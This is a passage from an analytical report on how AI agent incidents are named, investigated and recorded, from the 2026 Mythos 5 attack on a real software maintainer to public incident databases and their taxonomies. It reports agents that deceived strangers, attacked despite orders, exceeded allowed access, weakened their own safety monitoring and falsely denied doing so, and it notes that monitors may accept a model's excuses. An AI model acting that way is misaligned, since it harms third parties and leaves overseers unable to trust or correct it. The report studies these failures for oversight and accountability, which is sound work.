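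Anthropic, the developer, used the harshest phrase in either account, "a severe form of dishonesty", which describes the deception as a serious fault in the model. It added that it had never seen this kind of manipulation of real people in an earlier incident or in its internal tests. The closest thing to a euphemism came from Mythos 5 itself. According to XenoSpectrum, when a reviewer objected to the malicious code, the model called it an "honest mistake" and then tried to add it again.

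Anthropic had sounded different in August, when it said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That wording put the focus on the test, which AISI had designed, whereas AISI had a reason to emphasise the model. Both organisations had a stake in how the incident was explained, and it counts in their favour that each eventually published something awkward for itself.

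### "Motivated reasoning" or "momentum"

The two organisations disagree more about the cause than about the name. In AISI's technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to rerun the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. Before letting the model continue, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

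With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic replayed the original run from different points. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays that started early in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. When replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the record showed that the developers were real.

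These results are fairly consistent. A thought about harm made a large difference before the attack began, but evidence that arrived later made almost none. An explicit ban added late did work, in 22 of 25 runs. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's early edit put a thought into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits put facts into a summary. Still, anyone running such a test would do well to state the limits as orders at the start.

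"Momentum" describes this pattern without attributing a motive to the model. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology for finding arguments for the conclusion one wants. Järviniemi and colleagues use it because Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file.

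The researchers listed 15 kinds of faulty argument, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, so there were good arguments for believing that and only mistaken ones for denying it. A careless reasoner with no motive would also have produced a lopsided list.

Two other findings are harder to explain as carelessness. Mythos 5 argued badly more often than less capable Anthropic models did. As it got further into the task, it also became more inclined to call the maintainer simulated, though the evidence didn't support that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues think the "motivation" was probably to finish its task, but say this is difficult to establish.

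The choice between the two terms affects how developers respond. If the problem is momentum, they could interrupt long runs and make the model reconsider from scratch. If it is motivated reasoning, their monitoring may also fail, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the model's excuses. AISI's researchers say one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for that reason. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, its model for general release, would have flagged the July attack immediately. Both statements could be true, because they concern different incidents and safeguards.

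AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The figures below are the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
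| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models look far better here. They also did in Anthropic's replays, where they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. But they were much quicker to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in just 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has spotted the test may not behave well elsewhere, so AISI seems right, for now, to refuse to credit better training.

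A count of zero attacks can also hide why a model held back. When GPT-5.5 did so, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. The two models would look equally safe in a database that recorded only completed attacks.

### Three older names, and what they assume about intent

Researchers had names for misbehaving models well before 2026. The three best known make very different assumptions about intent.

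The term "reward hacking" became common in AI safety after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Developers train many systems by giving them a numerical reward for good results, and a system may find a way to earn the reward without doing the work. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision. The robot can learn that this raises its score without intending to deceive anyone.

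"Specification gaming" is close in meaning but places more of the responsibility on whoever wrote the instructions. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, popularised the term and defined it in a 2020 article as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack one block on another and rewarded it for the height of the first block's underside. The arm earned the reward by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

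Describing a model as "scheming" assumes that it has a goal, some understanding of its overseers and a plan to mislead them. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term for models that pretend to share their developers' aims during training in order to gain power later. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave it a wider meaning in 2024, covering any model that pursues goals of its own while hiding them from the people in charge.

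None of the three terms describes the July incident well. Specification gaming covers part of it, because AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, but it doesn't cover the later simulations in which Mythos 5 attacked despite a direct order not to. Reward hacking might explain how the model came to behave this way, but someone would have to examine its training to find out. Scheming fits worst, because Mythos 5 told its many lies to strangers, apparently in pursuit of the task its testers had set.

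AISI has also used a plainer word, "cheating". In July, before the incident, it published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. "Cheating" means only that a rule was broken, so two people reading the same log should be able to agree on whether it happened. But the word doesn't indicate how serious the harm was, since peeking at an answer and attacking a stranger's project could both count.

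Journalists used stronger language than AISI, which wrote that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* ran under a headline saying that agents had gone "rogue" again, and Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* described the deception as a choice. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and none tried to break out of the test environment, so "rogue" is misleading in suggesting that they escaped.

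### Recording several causes at once

A single name tends to suggest a single cause, but the July incident had several. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from safety engineering and sorts causes into three groups. System factors are properties of the AI system, such as its training data. Contextual factors are what the agent encounters during a task, such as instructions that someone has hidden in a web page. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handles what it encounters, such as misunderstanding a request.

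Applied to Mythos 5, the scheme gives something like this.

| Type of factor | Candidate in the July incident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that favoured finishing the task over respecting limits | Indirect |
| Contextual | Faulty instructions, open internet access and no live monitoring | Good evidence that they contributed, but they don't explain everything |
| Cognitive | Treating the maintainer as simulated, or not considering harm | Fairly strong, from the replays |

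Most of the evidence on context comes from AISI, which in some runs had mistakenly told the agent that the intended route was off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. That route lay inside the simulated network, so the figure is evidence that the agent was willing to break a rule, but not that it would attack strangers. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

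Anthropic tested the cognitive factor in something close to an experiment. It changed only whether the model's reasoning mentioned harm to real people, and attacks fell from 83% to 13%. Few investigators of drug reactions or plane crashes can rerun an event with one detail changed. Anthropic warns that its replays may not match the original conditions, and notes that another Claude model simulated the responses from websites and tools.

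The system factor is the one outsiders can't check. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training favoured finishing tasks, but say they lack the information about training to answer confidently. Anthropic has that information. The switched-off hacking filters are hard to classify, because they are a system factor if one regards them as part of the product, but a contextual factor if one regards removing them as part of the test. The first reading makes the model look more dangerous, and the second makes the test look less realistic.

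Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan also say an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. AISI had most of this for the July incident because it had run the test itself. An outsider investigating an agent that works inside the company that developed it starts with none of this.

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving OpenAI agents comes from OpenAI. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It had published six of them a month earlier, the first under a new disclosure framework. In one of those six, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

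Those six cases went by several names. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) describes plans for a "misalignment disclosure framework". The CBS News headline, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, puts "unexpected or concerning" in quotation marks. The headline of Fried and Sabin (2026) is *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, while the web page's title uses "misalignment".

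"Misalignment" is the most informative of these terms because it means the model departed from what its developer intended. "Unexpected or concerning" describes how the person reading the log feels, so it could cover both an agent that copied private files and one that wrote a strange comment in its own code. "Safety incident" is wider still. Someone searching a database for one of these terms could easily miss cases filed under the others.

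OpenAI also grades severity. It rated two of the four October cases "critical", yet it did not discover or disclose them until months later. A grade is useful to outsiders only if they can apply it themselves, as regulators can with the drug-safety definition of "serious". Without equally concrete criteria for "critical", no one can tell whether a developer has graded a case too low.

The figure of 19 is a minimum because it includes only what OpenAI found and chose to publish. It can't be converted into a rate because there is no indication of how much work OpenAI's agents did over the same months. In early September, Reuters revealed that the agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Within two weeks, OpenAI published the first cases under its new framework. The publicity may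 have sped this up, although OpenAI could already have been preparing the framework.

Disclosures like OpenAI's describe real incidents but don't show how often they happen. Outside tests can measure a rate, but only for simulated events. On 28 September AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, at a rate of 32%. But in 89% of its runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the 32% rate may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the real internet.

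### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

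"Over-persistence" is a reasonable hypothesis. AISI first explained the July incident in much the same way, saying that the agent kept pursuing its goal and looking for a way through. An agent that tries to remove every obstacle may remove a monitor just because it is in the way.

The hypothesis also predicts that an over-persistent agent should disable monitoring only when it gets in the way of the task. An agent trying to avoid oversight should be inclined to disable it either way. OpenAI could test this by replaying the two cases with a monitor that doesn't slow the agent down, much as Anthropic replayed the July attack.

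The false denial is harder to explain, because the agent had already done the work and lying about it removed no obstacle. It might have been an ordinary error, since agents on long tasks work from summaries and can lose track of what they did. Or the agent may have been trying to keep its result from being rejected, which would be a less innocent form of persistence.

"Benign" is the more questionable word because it describes the agent's supposed motive, while the risk comes from the result. If the monitoring is weaker, OpenAI is less likely to notice the next failure, whatever the agent's motive. Drug regulators avoid this confusion by judging seriousness and cause separately. Under that approach, OpenAI's two cases could be recorded as "serious, cause unknown", since OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

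To its credit, the company admitted this. A developer that just wanted to reassure people could have published only the word "over-persistence".

### The Medicare portal

The longest delay between an incident and notice of it involved the Australian government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

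His statement distinguishes the breach's small harm from the seriousness of what it revealed about who could get into a health system's data and how long the country could go without knowing. A single severity grade would combine the two. A developer grading its own incidents will naturally think first about the harm. The portal's owner also wants to know what the agent could have reached, and can't start checking until someone tells it about the breach.

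Even if the breach came on the last day of June and the notice on the first of September, the gap was about nine weeks. Drug and device makers usually get far less time, 15 or 30 days, but their deadlines run from the day the company learns of the event, so a fair comparison depends on when OpenAI found out. "Months later" could mean that the company took two months to notice the breach, which is a monitoring problem, or that it knew for two months before giving notice, which is a disclosure problem. Late device reports can be ambiguous in the same way.

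Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. In October it disclosed that during a test one of its models had sent police in Philadelphia an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". AISI was much faster in July. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th, stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering what had happened, and published an account a week later. It had the advantage that a team was running the test involved at the time and could start reading the agent's record within minutes.

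### What the logs allow, and who searches them

Many of these events would have stayed unknown without the developers' cooperation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is the clearest example. In July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

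Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. No journalist or regulator could have run these searches, and a company trying to hide its failures would have been unlikely to disclose the fourth incident.

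The large search may have missed some incidents. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, which suited the incidents Anthropic already knew about, but an agent that misbehaved entirely inside the company's own systems might have left no such sign. This stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. It is reassuring that the review found all four known incidents again. But if a model's excuses can persuade a monitor, they might also persuade another Claude model reading the transcript months later.

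"Misconfiguration" accurately describes how the models got onto the internet in the three July incidents, but it doesn't explain what they did there. In AISI's test, internet access was intentional, and Mythos 5 still attacked real people. Someone who read only the July label might have concluded that better test environments would solve the problem.

Outsiders can catch this sort of thing if they have the same record. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a small number of researchers at each organisation read the unredacted transcripts from July, and two teams then classified the same conduct separately. They used the same word for it but disagreed about the cause, and they published enough numbers for others to judge between their explanations. "Over-persistence" is the developer's interpretation of why its agents weakened their own monitoring, and a second team would need the logs to test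 it.

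## Public AI incident databases and their categories

People who have no access to a developer's logs can still look up AI failures in public databases. Four are widely used. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) collect their own cases. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds categories to the AIID's cases. The people who run these databases can't compel companies to disclose information, so they depend on what journalists, courts and companies have already made public.

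### Who runs them and who does the coding

The AIID opened in November 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it, and UL Research Institutes became a partner in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or official document. Human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, write a short summary and add tags from a controlled vocabulary. They also keep the full text of the source, so other people can read it and recode the case, as they can with the verbatim term in drug safety.

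The Collaborative is also looking for sponsors among companies that help others comply with AI rules. The AI Incident Database offers these sponsors "direct input into the development of the database". Unlike a drug manufacturer, these companies gain if failures look common and serious, because they sell protection against them. There is no sign that this has affected any record, but it is a reason to publish the sponsors' requests.

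The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. A company called Event Registry gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards.

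AIAAIC describes its repository as an independent, open, public-interest initiative. The repository is hand-curated and holds more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

The MIT tracker covers about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Simon Mylius developed its classification tool while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Arcola AI supplies the current version. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, with money from Coefficient Giving, paid for one researcher's work on the tracker's latest evaluation.

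| Database | Where its cases come from | Who assigns the categories |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions of news stories, court filings and official documents | Human editors, plus outside groups that add their own taxonomies |
| OECD monitor | News articles | OpenAI's language models |
| AIAAIC | Media coverage and public submissions | Human curators |
| MIT tracker | The AIID | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |

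### Near misses and allegations

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires that the system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm, and classifies an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm as a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm".

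These definitions differ most on near misses. Suppose a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to send money, and a bank employee stops the transfer. The AIID and AIAAIC would record an incident, while the OECD would presumably record a hazard. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that for a near miss to count, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. When a robot starts moving dangerously, the event is a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

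The July 2026 case in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project would probably qualify as an AIID incident, as a near harm, because a human maintainer refused the code. The simulated attacks that the UK AI Security Institute ran afterwards would be at most an "issue", the AIID's term for a danger that has not yet produced an incident. OpenAI's two cases of agents weakening their own monitoring are harder to classify, because they were real events but nobody outside the company is known to have come close to harm.

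Both databases contain allegations, although only the AIID's definition of an incident includes the word "alleged". The AIID's editors don't decide whether an accusation is true, and they write "reportedly" or "allegedly" until a court or regulator makes a finding or the company admits the event. The OECD does not independently verify the articles it uses, so its monitor also includes allegations, but marks them less clearly.

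The AIID is stricter about cause than drug-safety databases, which accept reports without first deciding whether the drug caused the harm. AIID editors should exclude a case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This rule keeps out stories that merely involve an AI company, but it also requires editors to judge cause before any incidents are counted. If a chatbot user develops delusions but might have become ill anyway, the AIID could exclude a case that a drug-safety database would keep.

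Experts and policymakers took more than 18 months to agree on the OECD's definition, according to the OECD, and left governments free to decide which incidents to cover. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework that uses the same definition and is meant as a global benchmark. The monitor already uses some of the framework's fields, such as industry and affected stakeholders, and the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

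### Three taxonomies and one hiring tool

The AIID's definition settles which cases get in. To sort them, it hosts three main taxonomies:

- The CSET taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, and harm that happened from harm that might. It also records details such as the sector.
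- Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) classifies technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and keep the passage of text that supports it.
- The MIT taxonomies classify cause and domain. The causal one asks whether a human or the AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The other sorts cases into seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, with about two dozen subdomains.

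AIID incident 37 is a good case for comparing the taxonomies. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built an experimental tool to score job applicants, and that the tool marked down women because it had learned from past applications, mostly from men. Amazon had abandoned the tool, and said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Applying each taxonomy's definitions to those facts gives roughly the following classifications, although the database's annotators may have chosen differently.

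| Taxonomy | Likely coding | What it makes visible | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Intangible harm to women applicants, either actual or only potential | Who may have suffered, and whether they did | Why the tool failed |
| GMF | Goal of ranking applicants; bias in the training data as a known or potential failure | The fault an engineer would need to fix | The effect on the women |
| MIT | Unintentional; unfair discrimination | How the case compares with many others | That it happened in hiring |

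Amazon's denial that recruiters relied on the scores affects two of the three classifications. If the denial is true, a CSET annotator might find no actual harm, and an MIT coder might choose "pre-deployment".

The MIT question about the main cause is the most awkward. Its definition of a human cause includes "choosing poor training data", which describes what Amazon's engineers did. But a coder could equally blame the AI, since the tool did the ranking. On the AI Incident Database page for the MIT taxonomy, 699 incidents have "AI" as the main cause, 281 have "human" and 8 have "other". Coders may have had to choose between a system and the people who built it, but a reader could easily take these figures to mean that machines cause 71% of the harm.

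The GMF taxonomy has a different gap. It is designed to identify technical failures, so it is of little use when someone deliberately uses a working system to do harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives deepfakes as an example. This gap affects many incidents. "Malicious actors and misuse" is the largest MIT domain on the AIID page, with 283 of 988 incidents.

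The other databases could usefully copy GMF's "known" and "potential" labels. These let an annotator mark a classification as a guess, which another annotator can upgrade if better evidence appears. A drug-safety coder, by contrast, has to pick a term even when the report is unclear.

### How much of the database has been coded

When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID in 2024, it held over 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications. Each taxonomy therefore covered only about a quarter of the database.

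Sidhu and colleagues say that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the full AI Incident Database (AIID). That seems true of classification by people, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative says its software has classified every AIID incident under the MIT taxonomies. The Initiative's tracker lists 1,600 incidents, while the AIID's own page shows MIT codes for only 988.

Full coverage doesn't help if the categories sort cases badly. On the AIID page, 958 of the 988 incidents are "post-deployment", so that field is almost useless for telling incidents apart. In the domain for AI safety and system failures, 253 of 261 incidents fall under "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight for the other four subdomains, one of which is AI "pursuing its own goals". A coder classifying the Mythos 5 attack would have to choose between those two headings or file it as a cyberattack under misuse.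 The first two roughly match the competing explanations of the attack, so choosing between them would mean taking a side in a dispute that the investigators have not settled.

### Looking for harm to workers

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether a policymaker could use the databases to find out how AI harms workers. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it held in August 2024, searched the news reports for seven terms and read the matches. Of the 127 incidents found this way, 57 concerned harm to workers.

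No single search term would have found most of them.

| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 11% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 19% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 37% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 39% |

The last column is calculated from Ledford's counts and is probably too generous, because the 57 incidents exclude any that matched none of the seven terms.

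The OECD monitor had a category for workers, which returned 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The category covered both people whose jobs AI had changed and people who build AI systems. The monitor marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all incidents. The figure was 70% in arts and entertainment. Ledford suspects that heavy press coverage, such as that of the Hollywood strikes, makes some industries look more affected than they are.

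Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed or reliable enough to support policy on workers. The study depended on judgements about what counts as a labour harm, and the OECD has since replaced its classification method. The AIID has also expanded its vocabulary, but its October 2026 list of preferred terms, which includes "road users" and "AI coding assistant users", still has no general term for workers. Editors can create one.

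The MIT taxonomy covers lost jobs and worse working conditions in its domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms. But the counts on the AIID page leave at most about 40 of the 988 incidents for that domain and human-computer interaction combined. Coders probably put many of Ledford's cases in other domains. A biased hiring tool is also a case of discrimination, and a robot that injures a warehouse worker is also a system failure. If a coder can pick only one domain, that choice tends not to show that a worker was harmed.

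### Do the coders agree?

There is very little evidence on how consistently annotators classify incidents. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review the result. Paeth and colleagues do not give a rate of disagreement, but they say that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement without eliminating it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

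In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for level of risk under EU law. The suicide specialists in the Columbia University study agreed far more closely, but they had narrower categories and case narratives written for the purpose, while the MIT reviewers had only what journalists had reported.

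The MIT team then compared eight language models' ratings with the labels the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several models matched these labels on severity, cause and domain at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. Four of the eight did worse than chance on EU risk levels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their ratings and suggested clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

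This is weaker evidence for automatic coding than it seems, because the team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents that it tested them on. It plans to hold some cases back next time. The comparison also favours the models. The human score measures agreement between two people working alone, so mistakes by either person lower it. Each model is compared with an agreed answer, so mainly its own mistakes lower its score. A model could therefore beat the human score without being more accurate than a single reviewer. The human score of 0.31 is also low.

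An earlier check found a similar problem with severity. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human gave. Small differences in the tracker's ratings are therefore too unreliable to show which incidents are more serious.

### When a developer's product is the coder

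The OECD monitor uses three OpenAI models. GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each news article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a danger and one describes actual harm, the monitor labels the event a hazard. o3-mini writes the title and summary and records the severity, the type of harm and who was affected. So when newspapers report that an OpenAI agent has breached a government portal, OpenAI's models determine whether the monitor lists it as an incident.

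The MIT tracker has the same problem with Anthropic. It uses Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the severity of incidents involving Claude, and in the June test a Claude model ranked first using instructions that a Claude model had helped write.

This differs from a drug company coding its own trial because the OECD and MIT write the instructions and can change models whenever they like, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sees the cases first. There is no evidence that either company's models are lenient towards their maker, but neither the OECD nor MIT appears to have published a test of this. As with misfiled drug reports, leniency towards one company would distort comparisons more than mistakes that affect every company equally.

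MIT has already run models from several developers on the same incidents. At little cost, it could run them again on a few hundred cases to check whether each model rates its own developer's failures as less serious than the other models do. Outsiders could also run this test, because the AIID publishes its source texts.

The human-edited databases also make some use of language models. Atherton and McGregor allow AIID editors to use them for research and drafting, but require editors to open every source and check the details.

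### Why the AIID doesn't choose one taxonomy

Drug regulators settled on MedDRA so they could count harms the same way. Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database (AIID), argued instead in 2021 that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The database therefore lets outside groups contribute taxonomies, and each group is responsible for its own, according to the AIID's *List of taxonomies*.

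Sidhu and colleagues largely support this. They think conflicting definitions cause problems because a definition can determine what a company must report, whereas taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. For example, an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat of the Amazon case needs to know about the training data, while an equality regulator needs to know who was disadvantaged.

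However, the resulting counts can't be combined. Nobody can work out how often biased training data leads to financial loss if one group coded causes for 188 incidents and another coded harms for a partly different set of 214. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating it would make the new figures hard to compare with the old ones.

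Mylius suggests recoding old cases under a common scheme, which language models make practical. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, did this with 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They used a language model to classify how companies and others responded to each incident, and succeeded for 6,893 entries. Many responses, such as lawsuits, restrictions and denials, did not fit existing categories, so the researchers added new ones. These accounted for 37% of the labels in both the AIID and AIAAIC, and 42% in the OECD monitor. The similar shares suggest that one scheme can work across all three, although they may partly reflect the same events appearing in each.

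Recoding can't fix differences in what the databases include or count as one incident. The AIID has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It has separate entries for some individual Tesla crashes, and one entry for an official investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become new events. The OECD gives its daily average as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,650 to 11,000 a year. The AIID has collected about 1,600 incidents in total. The gap between the two databases comes mostly from how they collect and count.

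Allowing several taxonomies, as the AIID does, seems defensible provided at least one covers every case and the source texts stay public. Differences in what the databases contain are a bigger obstacle to comparison. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat any of these incident counts as safety rates, because press coverage favours rich countries, famous companies and stories in English, and nobody knows how much AI use produced each count. Even merging two tags for the same company can change its total.

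### A registry built around mechanisms

A newer database covers a narrower range of incidents to record how failures happened. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public cases involving AI agents, up to 5 September 2026. They started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and the AIID, and merged the duplicates. Each record must have a source and a supporting quotation.

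The registry separates four questions that a word like "incident" combines: whether the agent acted, was the target of an attack, or said something that a person acted on; whether an attacker triggered the event; how the event became public; and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

Two cases from 2025 illustrate the last question. A coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues code this case as realised harm. Researchers also showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the email. The title of a paper on the Copilot flaw calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues code it as demonstrated because no harm to a customer was documented.

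| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but that figure depends almost entirely on how many security researchers publish their findings. The mix of record types can also exaggerate the danger of autonomy. Among generative systems that acted themselves, realised harm appears in 54% of records on fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those on simple assistants. Most of the assistant records are disclosed flaws and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure types, the figures were 45% and 42%. Some of the groups are too small for a precise comparison,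 but the registry clearly can't show that autonomy causes harm.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, so the set doesn't test whether an agent would delete a database unprompted by an attacker. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker. A database organised only by harm would have grouped the Replit case with other losses of property or money, many of which had nothing else in common with it.

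The registry has its own conflict of interest, which its creators disclose. Their employer sells security products for AI agents. One curator assigned or settled the first set of labels. A second person checked all of them but could see the curator's choices, so the check doesn't measure independent agreement. Others can still use the published quotations and coding rules to challenge a label.

Public sources also often lack the details the registry is meant to record. For 390 of the 487 cases, they don't establish whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in all 487.

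## What the law makes reportable, and who receives the reports

A government, unlike the people who run public databases, can force a company to report a failure, but only if the event fits the law's definition. The company is usually the first to judge whether an event fits, often before anyone else knows it happened. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act each define which events companies must report.

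### The definitions

The AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
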